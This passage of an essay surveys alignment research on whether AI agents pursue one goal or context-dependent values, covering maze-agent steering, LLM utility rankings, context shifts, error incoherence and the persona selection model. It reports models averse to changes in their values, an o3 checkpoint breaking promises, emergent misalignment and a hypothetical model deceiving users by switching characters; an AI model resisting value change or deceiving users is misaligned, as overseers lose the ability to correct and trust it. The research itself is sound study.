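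*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarizes a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town that tested this more directly. The agent plays Heist, a maze game in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. Mini and colleagues had found channels devoted to cheese, but this network uses the same channels for all the keys and the gem, at different levels of activity. In a test maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key 93 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the same constant to every number in one layer, it went for the green key 94 per cent of the time and could still navigate the maze. Adding a negative constant sent it to the red key in at most 52 per cent of trials.

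This is good evidence that one set of navigation skills can serve whichever target is active, as nostalgebraist and Ruthenis's critics argued. It fits less well with the idea that each goal has its own circuit. The unedited agent's behaviour also counts against the idea that it is a planner with the gem as its fixed target. With no locks in the way, such a planner would have gone straight to the gem, but the agent still collected a key that opened nothing. However, the added constant pushes the network's activity outside its normal range, so the agent may ordinarily choose its targets in some other way. The results also come from one game and mostly from one saved version of one network.

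All of these networks are very small. The Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has about 1.3 million parameters, while Qwen-3 14B, a fairly small language model, has 14 billion. Size may matter for planning in particular. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looked for internal features that anticipate an upcoming noun and so help a model choose between "a" and "an". It found many active in Qwen-3 14B but seldom any in smaller models. Each game-playing agent also trained on a single game with fixed rules, so it had little need for the heuristic generator that Ruthenis expects in more general agents.

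## Whether language models keep the same values across contexts

A language model will state a preference about almost anything, so researchers can ask it the same question in many settings and see whether the answer changes. A model with one fixed goal should rank final outcomes the same way in every setting, while a model whose values are a collection of shards can rank them differently, because different settings activate different shards.

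### One ranking from thousands of choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, because a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter whatever it stands for. Averaging over both orders then gives a 50–50 split between the outcomes.

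They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the answers as closely as possible:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. If the average utilities of two outcomes differ by 1 and each has a spread of 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time.

If a model's choices form a consistent ranking, utilities fitted to some pairs of options will predict its choices between others. Mazeika and colleagues found that such utilities correctly predicted GPT-4o's choices 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. Larger models were generally more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

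Simple probes could recover the utilities from the internal activity of a large Llama model but not a very small one. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This aversion resembles the self-protection Turner expects from a reflective agent, although Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values.

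A consistent ranking can come from one goal or from several shards with fixed weights, as it could in Brown and Young's maze agents. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the context enough to activate different shards. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, punctuation, wording and option labels, and also put the questions after long software logs, but the rankings hardly changed. However, these tests covered a narrow range of contexts, because the model was answering a bare questionnaire in all of them.

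### Ten lives for one

The best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody offered the model that trade. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b

and worked out which numbers of people had equal utility. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). With an invented value of 0.5 for a, a difference of 1.15 in b gives a rate of ten to one, while a difference of 0.35 gives two to one. Modest changes in the fitted utilities can therefore produce large changes in the exchange rate.

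One critic reran part of the experiment and suspected that the models were treating the options as two pieces of news and picking the better one. The critic rewrote the options so that each also stated who would die, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The paper's first author replied that the new wording described different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match. He or she added that exchange rates came much closer to one to one when models could reason before answering, and agreed that the models don't have a single utility function.

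After that concession, the finding of consistency still stands, but it is much weaker evidence for a single fixed goal. Another objection was that a model may answer a questionnaire differently from how it would act if lives depended on its answer. The museum question doesn't settle this, because the fire it describes is hypothetical.

### The same choice in a Reddit post and a school essay

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task during which a model had to pick an option: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or no task at all, which they call the neutral context. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before choosing. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

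In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including their "vibes" and how democratic they were. Changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons between contexts. For Llama-3.3-70B, it did so in 22 out of 60 comparisons, whereas rewording the prompt made a significant difference in 3 out of 30 and changing the randomness of the answers in 8 out of 150. All five models ranked countries of the Global South higher than usual in video blogs and lower than usual in the neutral context.

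The other experiment repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes. The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The formula for this correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an outcome moves and n is the number of outcomes. With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 still allows a typical move of about four places. That hardly matters for outcomes as far apart as a nuclear war and a gift of $100, but it can reverse the order of similar outcomes.

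| Type of outcome | Average move between contexts | Share of moves that were significant |
|---|---|---|
| Animals saved | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human lives | 2.9 | 24% |
| The AI's own shutdown or alteration | 2.7 | 22% |
| Power and resources for AIs | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% |

Some of these reversals concern safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video blog and for none in the other three contexts. A developer who tested only the neutral context would have missed this.

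Exchange rates changed more across contexts than rankings did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. Noise would produce some of this gap even if the true rate never changed, because the ratio compares the two most different of five noisy estimates. The average change between two contexts was a factor of 1.55.

The evidence on whether more capable models are more sensitive to context is mixed. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that they are, because Claude had the largest share of significant rank changes (33 per cent) and the small Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest (12 per cent). Claude's exchange rates also varied much more, by a median factor of 3.68 compared with 1.69. But outcomes moved about as far in both models' rankings, by an average of 2.6 places in Claude and 2.7 in the small Llama. Claude's choices may have been less noisy, which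 would make the same shift easier to detect.

Trhlik and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the model's preferences change between contexts or only its guess about what the user expects. A model whose only goal was to write what its user wanted would choose differently for a Reddit post and a school essay. It was similarly unclear whether the edits to the maze-solving network changed its motives or its beliefs. Trhlik and colleagues' result is evidence against the model applying one fixed ranking of outcomes in every task, but the model could still have a fixed higher-level goal, such as pleasing the user.

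### Steady errors and scattered ones

A model can also be inconsistent when nothing about the context changes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by doing something different each time. They normally gave a model each problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

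error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Their programming tasks show how the measure works. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test in a fraction q of attempts. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − q, of which (1 − q)² is bias and q(1 − q) is variance. The error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, which is q. A model that always passes the same half of its tests and fails the rest therefore scores 0, while one that passes every test half the time scores 0.5, although both have the same average result.

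Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. On science questions, programming problems and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, the models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder problems take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often as the shorter ones.

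Model size had less consistent effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions but tended to make less coherent ones on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Some of the added incoherence may reflect progress. In the programming example, a model's error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5 when it improves from never passing a test to passing it half the time. Such progress can't explain the difference between long and short attempts, which had similar success rates.

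Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently. Averaging several answers is a partial remedy. It divides the variance by the number of answers but leaves the bias unchanged, so if half the error is variance, averaging 32 answers reduces error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, to about 3 per cent. A re-aiming loop that compares an agent's attempts with one another could reduce variance in the same way, but it couldn't detect a mistake that all the attempts share. It also needs actions that the agent can repeat or undo.

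Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence comes only from tasks with a known right answer, where they believe training rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect steady errors to dominate if the training objective is wrong. The late o3 checkpoint that broke its promise in 87 per cent of attempts is a case of this kind. If we treat those attempts as repeats of one task with honesty as the target, the error-incoherence is only 0.13.

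The measure also doesn't test the shard view directly. A system of competing shards would have an error-incoherence of 0 if the same shards always determined its behavior on a given problem, even if quite different shards determined its behavior on the next one.

### A character learned in pretraining

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, note that a language model first learns to predict text. To continue a story well, it has to represent what the characters believe and want, so it learns to imitate many people, fictional characters and machines. Later training, called post-training, selects and refines one character, the Assistant. The model's behaviour then depends largely on what this character is like.

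On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. In its strictest form, the idea amounts to Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

where y is the reply that training reinforces and x is the prompt. Suppose the model initially gives a 99 per cent probability to a conscientious programmer, who writes insecure code unprompted 1 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent to a malicious one, who does so 50 per cent of the time. One example of insecure code raises the probability of the malicious programmer to about 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. The model should then behave like a malicious person in other areas too, which is what happens in emergent misalignment. If the prompt asks for insecure code, both programmers would write it, so the example reveals nothing about which of them is speaking. This explains why inoculation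 prompting works.

Marks and colleagues think the strict form is too strong, partly because of an experiment with an imaginary coin. The prompt, written in the user's voice, said that heads would mean a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, such as a probability puzzle, and tails one it dislikes, such as planning to poison a city's water. The model then had to complete the user's sentence about how the coin had landed. In one version it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions, the same network before post-training typically gave each about 50 per cent. The Assistant's preferences had affected text in the user's voice, in a setting very unlike post-training. Either the Assistant character's traits influence how the network writes other voices, or the network has acquired preferences of its own.

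Something other than a character might decide which character speaks. In one of their examples, a model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then deceive its users without either character lying. A switching rule like this is very close to a shard, because a context triggers it and reward strengthens it.

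Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behaviour their account covers. They expect that much longer post-training would leave more room for goals that belong to no character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they didn't notice the account getting worse.

### A parcel at the ward door

Suppose the delivery company uses a language model to direct its robots. The model learned the job in offices, and a nurse in a hospital asks it to keep a parcel outside a ward during an emergency. If the model is a shard economy, its answer depends on which rewarded situations this one resembles. If delays in offices always reduced its reward, it may send the robot in. If it is playing a conscientious dispatcher, it will probably wait, because such a person would, even though nobody rewarded it for waiting. If its only goal is prompt delivery, it will probably look for another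 way into the ward.

The three accounts make different predictions about other changes as well.

| Change | Shards | A character | A single goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation is unfamiliar | The model acts as it did in similar rewarded situations | It does what the character would plausibly do | It finds new means to the same end |
| Developers train it on narrow bad examples | Behaviour changes most in similar situations | It changes wherever a person who acted that way would be different | It changes everywhere if the goal changes, and otherwise very little |
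| The model makes the same choice in a different writing task | Its ranking can shift | Its ranking shifts if the task suggests a different speaker | Its ranking of final outcomes stays the same |

Emergent misalignment spreads from code to unrelated subjects, which fits a change of character better than a habit tied to programming. But the repaired GPT-4o misbehaved more often when its answers had to look like code, which fits the shard view well. The persona account can explain this only if the model treats the format as a clue to which character is speaking.

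The shifts between writing tasks seem slightly better explained by characters than by a history of rewards. Models from American, French and Chinese developers all shifted in the same direction when writing video blogs. Their post-training presumably differed more than their pretraining text, so the shared pattern probably comes from that text. Trhlik and colleagues also think pretraining is the likely source.

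### What the shard view predicted

In 2022, Pope and Turner defined a value as an influence on decisions that operates in some contexts, so they predicted before these experiments that a model's preferences would vary with context. A strict single-goal account predicted that preferences would stay the same. This was a modest success for shard theory, because psychologists have known for decades that people's choices depend on how a question is framed, and earlier studies had found the same in language models' answers to questionnaires. Shard theory also did not predict how large the shifts would be, or that preferences about animals would shift more than preferences about world events.

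Shard theory is compatible with most of the other findings but did not predict them. Turner expected an agent's shards to end up acting on one utility function and Pope doubted it, so shard theorists could have explained either rising or falling consistency in larger models. The theory can explain the spread of emergent misalignment if training strengthened some general malicious computation, but it could also have explained a narrow change. Because shards respond to context, the theory gave no particular reason to expect errors to become more scattered after longer reasoning.

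The persona account partly shares this weakness. The idea that language models imitate characters was already around in 2022, but Marks and colleagues set out their version after researchers discovered emergent misalignment. The persona account does give developers advice they can test, such as adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training text. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which more descriptions of good AI behaviour in pretraining led to a better-behaved assistant.

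A sharper comparison would be to reward a model for an odd preference, such as saving bees rather than elephants, but only when it writes news articles. If the preference is a shard, it should be strongest in similar articles and fade as the task becomes less like them. If training has changed the character, the preference should appear wherever the same sort of person would be speaking, even in a poem or a chat about gardening, along with other opinions that people who favour bees tend to hold.
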